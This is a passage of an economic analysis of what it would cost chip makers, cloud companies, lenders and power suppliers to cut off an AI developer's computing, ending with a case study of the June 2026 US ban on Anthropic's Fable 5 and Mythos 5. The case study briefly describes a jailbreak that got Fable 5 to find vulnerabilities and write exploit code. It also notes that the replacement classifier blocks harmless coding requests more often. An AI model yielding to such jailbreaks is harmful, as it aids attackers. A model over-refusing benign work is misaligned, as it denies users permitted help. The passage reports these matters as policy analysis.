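Nvidia could refuse a buyer with up to 15% of demand without losing sales, because other buyers' unfilled orders would absorb all the freed chips. Above 15%, the loss grows much faster than the buyer does. Refusing a buyer with 40% of demand would cost 25 times as much as refusing one with 16%, though the buyer is only two and a half times as large. In the decision rule, the resale share *r* falls as sales *S* to the customer rise, and both changes increase the cost of a cutoff. This supports the erosion claim fairly strongly, at least for a project whose demand grows faster than the rest of the market.

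The estimate could be off in either direction. Buyers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need, so the real queue may be smaller than $127 billion. Nvidia warns that customers may also postpone purchases because they lack data-centre space, power or money. On the other hand, the refused developer's users would presumably move to its rivals, which would then want more chips. That would help Nvidia's sales, but it could also undo much of the cutoff's benefit.

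If an AI buyer dropped out during a glut, the other buyers would already have all the chips they wanted at the going price, so Nvidia would lose nearly the whole sale or have to offer a discount. In 2018, cryptocurrency miners stopped buying graphics cards, which left a surplus. Nvidia is still defending a shareholder lawsuit over what it said at the time about miners' demand.

A glut would hurt Nvidia more now because it has promised to buy so much from its suppliers. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, and it can cancel or reschedule only some of them. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, so a refusal early enough to stop production would cost it about three-quarters of the lost revenue. If it still had to pay for the components, the cost would be closer to the full amount.

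### TSMC and the memory makers

The factories up the supply chain depend more on Nvidia than on any AI developer. TSMC earned 22% of its 2024 revenue from its largest customer and 12% from its second-largest, according to its annual report. Analysts generally believe these are Apple and Nvidia, respectively. Nvidia's share has probably risen since, because its sales have grown so fast.

Nvidia's supply commitments are mostly for memory and manufacturing capacity, so a large part of that $390 billion will presumably go to TSMC, SK Hynix and their competitors. In July, the commitments included $92 billion for the rest of fiscal 2027, $87 billion for fiscal 2028 and $88 billion for fiscal 2029, with very little after that.

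The long commitments make it less certain that a supplier could replace a lost buyer. SK Hynix could easily find another buyer for this month's memory. But if it broke with Nvidia, it might also lose orders for 2028, by which time new factories may have ended the shortage. A supplier with a three-year contract has to consider what its chips or memory will be worth over all three years, and today's shortage is only a guide to their value in the first part of that period.

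Like ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix would struggle to cut off a single AI developer. They would need Nvidia's help, or they would have to stop supplying Nvidia and lose all its business. The exception is a chip that only one developer uses.

### Chips designed for one buyer

Nvidia sells roughly the same products to everyone, so it can sell one customer's order to another. Broadcom's AI business instead helps particular customers develop their own chips, starting with Google. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators designed by OpenAI, which would draw as much power as several large cities.

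If Broadcom refused to deliver finished chips to OpenAI, it would struggle to find another buyer. OpenAI is designing the chips for its own models and software, and another company might not have the right to use them. Google's chips would be easier to redirect because Google uses them for its own models and rents them to others. If Anthropic lost its supply, somebody else would probably use the chips.

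A chip with only one market can be expensive for its maker. In early 2025 Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 chips and related purchase obligations. It had designed the H20 for China to comply with American export rules, which then became stricter. Nvidia lost that money during a worldwide AI boom, when buyers elsewhere were waiting for its other products.

A custom chip supplier loses more money the later it cuts off a project. Before production starts, TSMC can give the factory time to another design and SK Hynix can send the memory elsewhere, so Broadcom loses its engineering costs and expected profit. After production, it may lose almost the full price of the chips. A withholder worried about a project with custom chips would therefore do much better to refuse early, but it is also likely to know least then about how dangerous the project's next model will be.

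OpenAI also depends on Broadcom more than it would on a seller of standard chips, because it can't take a half-finished design to another company without delay. In Emerson's terms, a custom chip may make the relationship more cohesive without giving either side a power advantage.

### Credit, guarantees and shares

A prepayment can make it awkward for a supplier to refuse to deliver, since it has to return the money or risk a lawsuit. Nvidia held $2.8 billion of customer advances in July, up from $160 million in January but still very small relative to its sales. It extends much more credit to its customers than they extend to it. Customers owed Nvidia $63 billion for products it had already delivered, and one direct customer owed 22% of that, about $14 billion. Nvidia now gives some buyers up to a year to pay, though only those with strong credit ratings. A customer that Nvidia cut off might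 delay payment, but companies with good credit don't usually default on their debts.

Nvidia's guarantees for less creditworthy buyers could constrain it more. In August 2026, it agreed to cover part of OpenAI's rent and power payments at a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, up to a total of $105 billion, if OpenAI defaults in certain ways. In return, the site will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. The guarantees take effect one building at a time, starting in fiscal 2029, and cover 20-year leases, but they end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

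A cutoff in 2026 wouldn't trigger any of these payments. But if Nvidia cut OpenAI off in 2030 and OpenAI defaulted as a result, Nvidia might have to pay OpenAI's rent, at least until another tenant moved in. Each building that opens will therefore give Nvidia more reason to keep OpenAI in business, whether or not OpenAI's share of Nvidia's sales grows.

Nvidia has a similar arrangement with several AI clouds. They buy its equipment, and it promises to rent whatever capacity they can't sell to others, up to $36 billion in total. If a cutoff emptied one of their data centres during a shortage of computing capacity, the cloud would soon find new customers. In a glut, Nvidia would lose sales of new chips and have to rent back some of the chips it had already sold.

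According to The Information's *Nvidia's Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers*, Nvidia has a commercial reason to support smaller buyers because it relies heavily on a handful of large ones, some of which may cut back. Helping new customers grow reduces that reliance, but it replaces customers who pay from their own cash with customers who need Nvidia's credit, and Nvidia would lose more if one of them failed.

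Suppliers also own shares in their customers. Nvidia held $99 billion of equity investments in July and had promised another $25 billion to AI developers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies. Gains on its investments made up about 17% of its pre-tax profit in the first half of the year. Nvidia doesn't report how much of its investment is in frontier AI projects, though in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. If a cutoff halved the value of a $10 billion stake, Nvidia would lose $5 billion. Its net profit in the October quarter was $65 billion, so a stake of that size probably wouldn't determine its decision about a cutoff. It would usually lose much more in sales.

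AMD, Nvidia's main rival in standard AI chips, announced a deal in October 2025 that gave its customer OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI can exercise them in stages as it buys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets, the highest being $600. At that price, the shares would be worth $96 billion.

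These warrants give OpenAI a stronger reason to keep buying from AMD than they give AMD to keep selling to OpenAI. If OpenAI bought from someone else, it would give up shares worth far more than an ordinary discount. If AMD stopped selling to OpenAI, it would avoid issuing the remaining shares, but it would lose a customer it had paid a great deal to attract. AMD's share price would probably fall too, since it rose by about a quarter on the day of the announcement. That would cost AMD's executives money, because they are paid partly in shares.

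### Buyers that make their own chips

A buyer can rely less on a chip maker by designing its own chips, as Google and Amazon have done. Investors in Nvidia tend to see this as a danger. In Fortune (2025), the analyst Dave Novosel called Nvidia's reliance on two anonymous customers a "significant risk", though he was somewhat reassured by their large cash reserves and expected spending.

In-house chips have two opposite effects on the cost of a cutoff. If a developer gets all its computing from Nvidia's chips and accounts for 25% of demand for them, refusing it would cost Nvidia $85 billion in sales, on the estimate above. If the developer moved half of its work to Google's chips and other buyers' orders stayed the same, its share of demand for Nvidia's chips would fall to about 14%. However, Nvidia's queue of unfilled orders would also be shorter, because the developer would be ordering less.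 Nvidia would have about $741 billion of demand for $720 billion of chips, and refusing the developer would still cost it around $85 billion, since the other buyers would want no more than before.

So a developer that starts buying some of its chips elsewhere doesn't necessarily become cheaper for Nvidia to refuse. In this example, Nvidia would replace the lost sales with orders it had been turning away. Those buyers would then no longer be waiting if Nvidia later cut the developer off and had to replace its remaining purchases. The cutoff would also achieve less, because the developer would keep half of its computing.

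Nvidia would lose less if it used the spare capacity to win new customers, or made fewer chips. If the developer was going to leave altogether within a few years, Nvidia would give up only the sales it would have made until then. A supplier may be more willing to refuse a customer that is already leaving, though by then the refusal may hardly matter to the customer.

In-house chips do much less to reduce buyers' dependence on companies further up the supply chain, because the same few factories make both these chips and Nvidia's. When a developer moves from Nvidia's chips to Google's, TSMC may well make both. TSMC's sales then depend less on which company designs the chips and more on how much AI computing the world buys.

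## Cloud companies, lenders and power suppliers tied to one AI developer

A chip maker usually gets paid soon after it ships a chip, but a cloud company builds a data centre, fills it with chips and then collects rent for years, so it has always spent a lot that it hasn't yet earned back. If it borrowed to build, its lenders are waiting for that rent too. Some cloud companies also own shares in the developers they serve. All of this adds to what they might lose in a cutoff, though the amount varies enormously between companies.

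### What the developers have promised to pay

American companies report sales they have signed but not yet delivered as "remaining performance obligations", or contract backlog. Several of the largest cloud backlogs depend heavily on one AI developer.

| Cloud company | Backlog | Date | Known commitments from one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $625 billion | December 2025 | OpenAI, about 45% |
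| Amazon | $578 billion | September 2026 | Anthropic, at least $110 billion (19%) |
| Oracle | $523 billion | November 2025 | OpenAI, reportedly $300 billion (57%) |
| Google | $240 billion | December 2025 | Anthropic, at least $121.3 billion, mostly agreed later |
| CoreWeave | $132.5 billion | September 2026 | OpenAI, up to $22.4 billion by September 2025 |

Microsoft disclosed OpenAI's share in its January 2026 results. The Oracle figure comes from a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report. The older backlogs have probably grown a lot, because Amazon's more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026. Oracle's grew by $26 billion between June and August alone, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, an account of the company's September earnings call.

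Anthropic's side of these contracts is the best documented. Its amended stock-market prospectus of 2 November reported about $895.4 billion in total purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google by 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by 2033. Anthropic owes these amounts even if it doesn't use the capacity.

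A minimum payment protects the cloud company if Anthropic leaves, but not if the cloud company refuses to deliver. Anthropic can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. A cutoff would meet that condition, so Anthropic would no longer owe the rest of the $110 billion, and Amazon could owe damages.

How much this would cost Amazon depends on the price of computing. Spread evenly, the contract is worth about $11 billion a year. Oracle told analysts on its September call that it had renewed or resold all the chips coming off contract that quarter at a 20% premium, though most were at least four years old. If Amazon could resell Anthropic's capacity on similar terms, it would take in $13.2 billion a year, $2.2 billion more than under the contract. But Anthropic would have to pay about $2.2 billion more for replacement computing, and a court would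 normally make Amazon pay that difference. Amazon's extra revenue would roughly cover those damages, but not its legal fees or any claim for Anthropic's lost business.

If prices instead fell by half during a glut, which is quite possible within ten years, Amazon would lose $5.5 billion a year, or about $50 billion over the rest of the contract.

These calculations cover capacity that already exists. Oracle expects to turn only about half of its backlog into revenue within three years, and much of the rest depends on data centres it hasn't finished. As with custom chips, refusing early would cost less, because Oracle would avoid most of the construction cost. Backlog is therefore a poor estimate of what a cutoff would cost, and the cost rises as data centres open.

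Microsoft may also be able to withhold computing less visibly, by delivering new capacity late. Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the computing it rents from others was running late, so a deliberate delay might look like an unintended one, at least for a while. It would slow Anthropic's growth without affecting the computers Anthropic already uses.

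### The supplier that can leave on 90 days' notice

SpaceX can leave its contracts to supply Anthropic much more easily. They let either side leave on 90 days' notice, but only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*).

SpaceX would still lose a large part of its revenue if it ended the contracts. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided about $5.0 billion, or 34.5%, of its third-quarter revenue. At full delivery, the contracts are worth about $3.1 billion a month. If SpaceX's other revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would then provide about half of the total. SpaceX would keep its legal right to leave, but using it would mean losing more revenue as Anthropic buys more.

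Anthropic could probably absorb the cost of a break with SpaceX. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, software changes and slower service, a small fraction of its cash. Finding replacement computers would be harder. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing at prices well above those in its long contracts, which contributed to an operating loss of $567 million.

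### Shareholders without votes

Amazon, Google and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that Amazon invested $5 billion in April 2026 and agreed to add up to $20 billion if Anthropic met certain milestones. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in November 2025, when Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft also held about 27% of it.

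These investments have become very valuable. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mostly on its Anthropic shares (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). In November 2026, Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares to the public at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*).

At that valuation, a hypothetical 10% stake would be worth $150 billion. If a cutoff halved Anthropic's share price, the owner would lose $75 billion, which is almost seven years of Anthropic's average minimum payments to Amazon. A cloud company that invested early and heavily could, unlike Nvidia, lose more on its Anthropic shares than on its sales to Anthropic.

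The shares give these companies little power over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its "strategic business partners" mainly hold Class N stock, which normally carries no votes. A cloud company worried about Anthropic's next model would share in the losses from a cutoff, but couldn't vote its shares to change Anthropic's plans. It could reduce its exposure by selling some of the stock, which generally becomes ordinary voting stock when an unrelated buyer acquires it.

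### When the supplier also sells a rival model

Google sells its own Gemini models, and SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI. Amazon and Microsoft also make models, though customers use them less. If one of these companies cut Anthropic off, some of Anthropic's customers would probably switch to the supplier's own model, and the supplier could use the freed chips for its own research. Forlini also notes that suppliers may learn about Anthropic's business and computing needs and use that knowledge to compete with it. Anthropic describes this to investors as a risk.

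The cost of a cutoff therefore needs one more term:

$$C = S(1-r) + V(1-a) + L - G$$

Here *G* is the profit the withholder makes from customers who switch to its own products. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic sells about $68 billion a year. If a supplier won a quarter of those sales and kept half as profit, *G* would be $8.5 billion. Suppose it could also resell all the computing and easily replace Anthropic's services, and expected $3 billion in legal and political costs. Then *C* would be −$5.5 billion, so the supplier would profit from the cutoff even if it thought Anthropic was completely safe.

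If the same supplier held the 10% stake and the cutoff halved the value of its shares, *C* would rise to about $70 billion in the first year. Investments by cloud companies can therefore protect a developer from rivals that control its computing, but they protect it equally well when the supplier has a good reason to cut it off.

A threat to cut off a developer is easier to believe from a supplier that is also a rival than from an ordinary supplier, but it is less useful for restraining dangerous AI. The developer may reasonably suspect that safety is an excuse, and a competition regulator may agree. Moving the business to a competitor may also remove very little of the risk, as with resold chips.

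### Builders that borrow against one tenant

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can pay for most of their data centres from the cash their other businesses earn, but smaller AI clouds mostly can't. CoreWeave owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September and paid $846 million in interest that quarter, four times its operating income (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Lenders holding $41.6 billion of that debt can claim against CoreWeave itself as well as against particular chips or contracts (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*).

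CoreWeave's largest customer provided 30% of its revenue that quarter, and the next largest provided 24%. At Nebius, another AI cloud, the largest provided 33%. The filings identify customers only by letter, and CoreWeave may give the same letter to different companies in different periods, so Sean (2026) warns in *Customer Concentration, Explained* against assuming that a falling percentage means a customer is leaving. CoreWeave's largest customer was paying it about $1.1 billion a quarter, more than the company's whole interest bill.

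In the current shortage, CoreWeave might replace that customer quickly and at a higher price. Its managers told analysts that older chips rented for 30% to 50% more than in the previous quarter. But its lenders may object. CoreWeave was planning a new loan backed by customer contracts, at an interest rate of 7% to 7.5%, about half what its riskier bonds pay. Lenders accept the lower rate because they trust the customers to pay. Cutting off one of those customers would probably break the terms of the loan and let the lenders demand their money back, which would in effect give them a veto over the cutoff.

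Anthropic's expansion also relies on debt taken on by others. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of it, including about $35 billion to buy Google-designed chips. Forkast counts $71 billion of chip-lease debt, which overlaps with Epoch AI's total. In a typical arrangement, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a company whose only business is to borrow money, buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover part of the shortfall on roughly $30 billion of this debt if the chips turn out to be worth too little to repay it. If Broadcom helped cut Anthropic off and Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom might have to pay the lenders who financed the chips.

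The wider market is harder to measure because many of the lenders are private funds. In January 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, estimated that private credit funds had more than $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI-related companies. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, and that about half the money would come from outside investors, mostly as debt.

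### If a developer stops paying

Suppose a data-centre builder has borrowed $8 billion to buy $10 billion of chips, and rents them all to one AI developer. A large cloud company then cuts the developer off, though the builder doesn't. The losses could spread like this:

1. The developer can't serve many of its customers with its remaining computers. They leave, and it stops paying the builder.
2. The builder has an empty data centre and still owes $8 billion. If other developers want the space, it finds a new tenant and the trouble ends here.
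3. If nobody wants the space at the old rent, the chips are worth less, because their value depends on what they can earn.
4. The builder defaults, and its lenders seize the chips and sell them. If the chips have lost 20% of their value, the lenders get all their money back. If they have lost 60%, the lenders recover $4 billion and lose the other $4 billion.
5. Selling so many chips at once pushes prices down further, which weakens the collateral behind loans to other builders. Lenders become cautious, and builders order fewer new chips.

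Anthropic is unlikely to start this chain soon. It owes $69.8 billion in the year after September 2026, and its cash at that point plus the proceeds of its share sale come to about three times that amount. Its position is less secure in the longer term, because most of its revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, it had about $10.8 billion of signed sales still to deliver, and it has promised its suppliers more than 80 times as much.

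Current rents suggest that the chain would stop at the second step if one developer lost its supply today. Oracle reported in September that its customers were using 97.9% of its AI chips. But a government that feared all frontier AI might cut off every leading project at once. Few tenants would then remain for the empty buildings, and lenders would probably lose more than if only one developer were cut off.

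Lenders can also become nervous before any tenant leaves. Although its backlog was growing, CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% of their value in October 2026 amid fears of an AI bubble, according to trend's *US-Cloud-Anbieter CoreWeave übertrifft Erwartungen* (2026). In November the company said it wouldn't issue more unsecured debt at the parent company at current interest rates.

If lenders pulled back, they could in effect cut Anthropic off without anyone having decided to do so. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments involve contracts that one side can still end, or that depend on conditions such as the supplier finding financing, facilities or permits. Even if Anthropic could borrow easily, it might not get its data centres, because the companies building them might be unable to borrow. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion before October 2027,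 so a lending freeze would mostly affect its later growth.

### Who would survive a collapse

In March 2026, Reuters Breakingviews described a wide collapse, and other analysts have explained how one might spread. Daleep Singh, a former US deputy national security adviser who now works for the investment manager PGIM, described much of the chain above in Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*. He thinks other technology companies buy chips partly because they fear being left behind, so they would buy fewer if OpenAI stumbled. As much as half of the investment lifting American growth might then stop. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT, said the "whole interlocking structure just freezes solid".

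The economist Gary Smith had argued the opposite in November 2025, in a MarketWatch article excerpted in Mind Matters' *If OpenAI fails, would the tech industry suffer?*. He compared the leverage of technology companies with that of banks in 2008. A firm's leverage ratio is its assets divided by the part its owners paid for. If the ratio is 10, a 10% fall in the value of the assets leaves the owners with nothing, and if it is 40, a 2.5% fall does the same. Smith puts commercial banks in 2008 above 10 and investment banks between 30 and 40, while most large technology companies have little or no leverage and so could survive losing what OpenAI owed them.

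Smith is probably right about Microsoft, Amazon and Google. But his argument doesn't fit a builder like the one above, which owns $10 billion of chips and borrowed $8 billion to buy them. Its assets are five times its equity, so a 20% fall in chip prices would wipe out its equity. CoreWeave is closer to this case, as are companies that exist only to own and lease chips. The fear of a wide collapse applies much more to these companies and to any lender that made too many similar loans.

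Oracle is in between. It is large and profitable, and in September Oracle (2026) reported a 55% rise in quarterly earnings per share. But it expected to spend $90 billion to $95 billion on equipment and buildings this fiscal year, about as much as its forecast revenue. It has started to pass some of the risk to customers, who pay in advance or bring their own chips under its newest contracts.

Smith's argument shows that the biggest cloud companies could afford to cut off an AI developer, but not that they would be willing to. Microsoft could survive without OpenAI, but its managers would have to explain why they had put about 45% of the company's backlog at risk. CoreWeave probably wouldn't make a cutoff that threatened to bankrupt it, so someone else would have to.

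### Electricity

Power contracts can last much longer than chip leases. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, while its leases on Broadcom's equipment run for five. Under "take-or-pay" terms, Anthropic pays a minimum amount whether or not it uses what it has reserved. It also covers uncapped fuel costs at some planned sites with their own gas-fired generators, and has guaranteed up to $500 million of another company's power contract.

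If a power station on the public grid loses a data centre as a customer, it can usually sell the electricity to someone else, though perhaps at a lower price. A gas plant built beside one data centre may have almost no other buyers until a new tenant arrives or somebody builds a grid connection. The data centre may depend just as much on the plant. If the plant's owner switched off the power, the chips would stop almost at once, but the owner would lose its only income and, by breaking the contract, probably its right to the minimum payments.

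Public utilities also face a legal obstacle. In the United States, a regulated utility generally has to serve any customer in its area who accepts its published terms, regardless of what the customer uses the electricity for. It can disconnect a customer who doesn't pay or whose equipment is unsafe, and it can delay a new connection if the grid lacks capacity. It probably can't lawfully refuse service because it believes a customer's AI model is dangerous. A private generator has no such duty, but it has to honour its contracts.

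State officials can change these terms. In 2025, Ohio's utility regulator approved rules that make new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. The same year, Texas passed a law that lets its grid operator cut power to large new users during emergencies. The law is meant to prevent blackouts, but the equipment it requires could also be used for a cutoff ordered for another reason.

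A government that wanted to cut off a project's electricity would therefore probably have to pass a law or use emergency powers, instead of waiting for a utility to volunteer. It would also have to decide who paid for the plant afterwards. If its order freed the developer from a 20-year contract, the plant's owners and lenders would take the loss, unless the government compensated them or other customers paid through higher bills.

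## What customers lose when a leading model is withdrawn

When somebody cuts off an AI developer, its customers lose a tool, and their loss affects the decision in two ways. Some customers could impose a cutoff themselves, such as a chip maker whose engineers write code with Claude or a government whose agencies use it. Their loss is the *V*(1 − *a*) part of the decision rule, which is the value of the project's services minus what a substitute can replace. Other customers can only complain, sue and lobby, which adds to the political and legal cost, *L*. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 gives some evidence about both kinds of loss.

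### How reliance on one model builds up

A company usually spends months adjusting its instructions until a particular model gives reliable answers. It also builds checks around the mistakes that model tends to make, and its staff learn which jobs they can trust the model with. A programmer can switch the company's software to another model by changing a few lines of code, but the new model will make different mistakes. If the company has tuned a version of the old model on its own data, it usually can't take that version to another developer.

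Withdrawing a model disrupts customers more when they use it as an agent, which carries out whole tasks with little supervision. An employee who loses a chatbot can still write their own emails. But if an agent disappears halfway through moving a database, somebody has to find out what it had finished, and the company may no longer employ anyone who used to do the job.

The customer can lose in two ways. It pays a one-off cost to switch, and then it keeps losing money for as long as the replacement is worse. Let *K* be the switching cost, *v* the weekly value of the lost model, and *a*, as before, the share of that value a substitute can replace. Over *T* weeks, a customer that waits for the model to return loses *vT*, and one that switches loses *K* + (1 − *a*)*vT*. Switching is better if

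$$T > \frac{K}{a \times v}$$

Suppose the model is worth $100,000 a week to a company and switching costs $150,000 (both figures are invented).

| | Substitute replaces 90% | Substitute replaces 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Switching pays if the model is gone for | more than 12 days | more than 5 weeks |
| Smallest loss over 18 days | $176,000, by switching | $257,000, by waiting |
| Smallest loss over a year | $670,000, by switching | $3.8 million, by switching |

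When customers have a good substitute, the switching cost makes up most of their loss over 18 days but less than a quarter of their loss over a year. Losses from a short withdrawal are therefore a poor guide to losses from a permanent one, especially if the model has no close rival.

Most businesses could still manage without any model. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's survey for the third quarter of 2026 found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it every day. The daily users would notice a withdrawal immediately.

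Figures on how many firms use several developers are older and less direct. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025. Of their companies, 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier, but some of those models may have come from the same developer. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found the same year that only 11% of the teams it surveyed had changed supplier in the previous 12 months, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. Young companies may be more flexible. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey of founders backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half ran most of their live services on open-weight models. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run these models, so the developer can't take them back.

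### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and has strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the issue with US officials on Friday, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so a large stake doesn't always stop a supplier from reporting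 a problem to officials. But Jassy reportedly raised concerns about frontier models in general, and he may not have expected a ban.

That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The company had 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't sort its users by nationality in that time, so it withdrew both models worldwide. In his letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times (2026).

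The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two legal grounds in the letter. One was a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other was a power to require licences when goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China. Both were hard to justify, because the department had advised companies for years that using cloud software from abroad didn't count as an export.

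Officials said the jailbreak was the reason for the ban, but not everyone believed them. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch only days earlier. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two other theories: that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without permission, and that the ban continued the company's quarrel with the Pentagon. The administration denied the second theory, although Hegseth linked the two disputes in a social media post.

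Lutnick sent another letter on 26 June that let a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The list had about 100 organisations, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026). The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but it did not restore access to Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began returning to users worldwide the next day.

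### What customers did, and what it cost them

Customers could switch to Anthropic's older models, which the order didn't affect, or to a rival's. Moving to an older Claude model was probably easy, because customers could keep the same contract and most of their software. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses with the withdrawn models built into their operations "stopped mid-task". Renting the models through several clouds protected companies if one cloud failed, but they still lost access on all of them at once, because the order applied to Anthropic and every cloud needed Anthropic's permission to offer the models.

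The most detailed complaint came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Its software team includes Canadians working from Canada. Legion sued the government on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform". But Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Anthropic withdrew it. Legion may have adopted the model unusually fast, and it had to claim serious harm because it was asking a judge for urgent relief, so its complaint is poor evidence of what a typical customer lost.

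There are few solid figures for customers' losses, but indirect evidence suggests the losses were modest. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) put Anthropic's June sales at an annual rate of nearly $47 billion. The rate was about $68 billion in the third quarter, so customers didn't leave in large numbers. Anthropic may also have lost little during the ban. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) explained that the company was subsidising Fable 5 for subscribers during the first two weeks, so the government "in effect shortened" the period in which Anthropic's most expensive model lost money.

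How much quality customers lost also depended on the task. Anthropic tested older and rival models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found all of them, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. Customers lost almost nothing by switching models for that kind of work. Programmers with harder problems probably lost more, since Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described developers as "wowed by the leap in capability".

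Some of the quality loss continued after the ban ended. To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier (a small AI system that screens requests), which blocks harmless coding requests more often than the old one did. Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead.

### Why the ban ended

Customers and their allies pushed for the government to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter that had more than 40 signatories within two days, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). DW later counted more than 170. The signatories argued that the ban hurt people defending computer systems more than people attacking them. On 18 June, members of Congress questioned the order's legal basis in a letter published by Liccardo's House office (2026). Investors also worried,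 and Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank pointed out that businesses can't rely on a tool the government might switch off, and the companies building data centres need those businesses to keep buying.

The restrictions may instead have been lifted because Anthropic fixed the problem. US officials told the company during the talks that they would lift them once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). One official had told the Financial Times much the same in the first few days. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Government researchers tested it, and agency heads then approved the changes one by one, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

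The order in which access returned fits the security explanation better. Fable 5 had far more users, so a government giving in to customers would probably have released it first. Lutnick instead started with Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, and only for organisations he trusted. The government also refused a British request for an exemption. But the trusted organisations run and defend critical infrastructure, and the open letter had emphasised the harm to defenders, so complaints may have influenced who regained access first.

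The security explanation is weaker, though, if Anthropic's tests were right. In that case the ban had removed very little risk (*e* in the decision rule was close to zero), because attackers could get the same help from models that stayed on sale. A government that realised this would have had good reason to lift the ban, and the new classifier would have let it do so without admitting a mistake. The classifier was probably necessary for the ban to end, and pressure from customers may have made officials keener to accept it. The public record doesn't show how much sooner the ban ended as a result.

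The government also gained from the settlement. According to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, staff to work alongside government testers, and a "significant" share of computing power for government research. The law firm Spencer Fane noted that the department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

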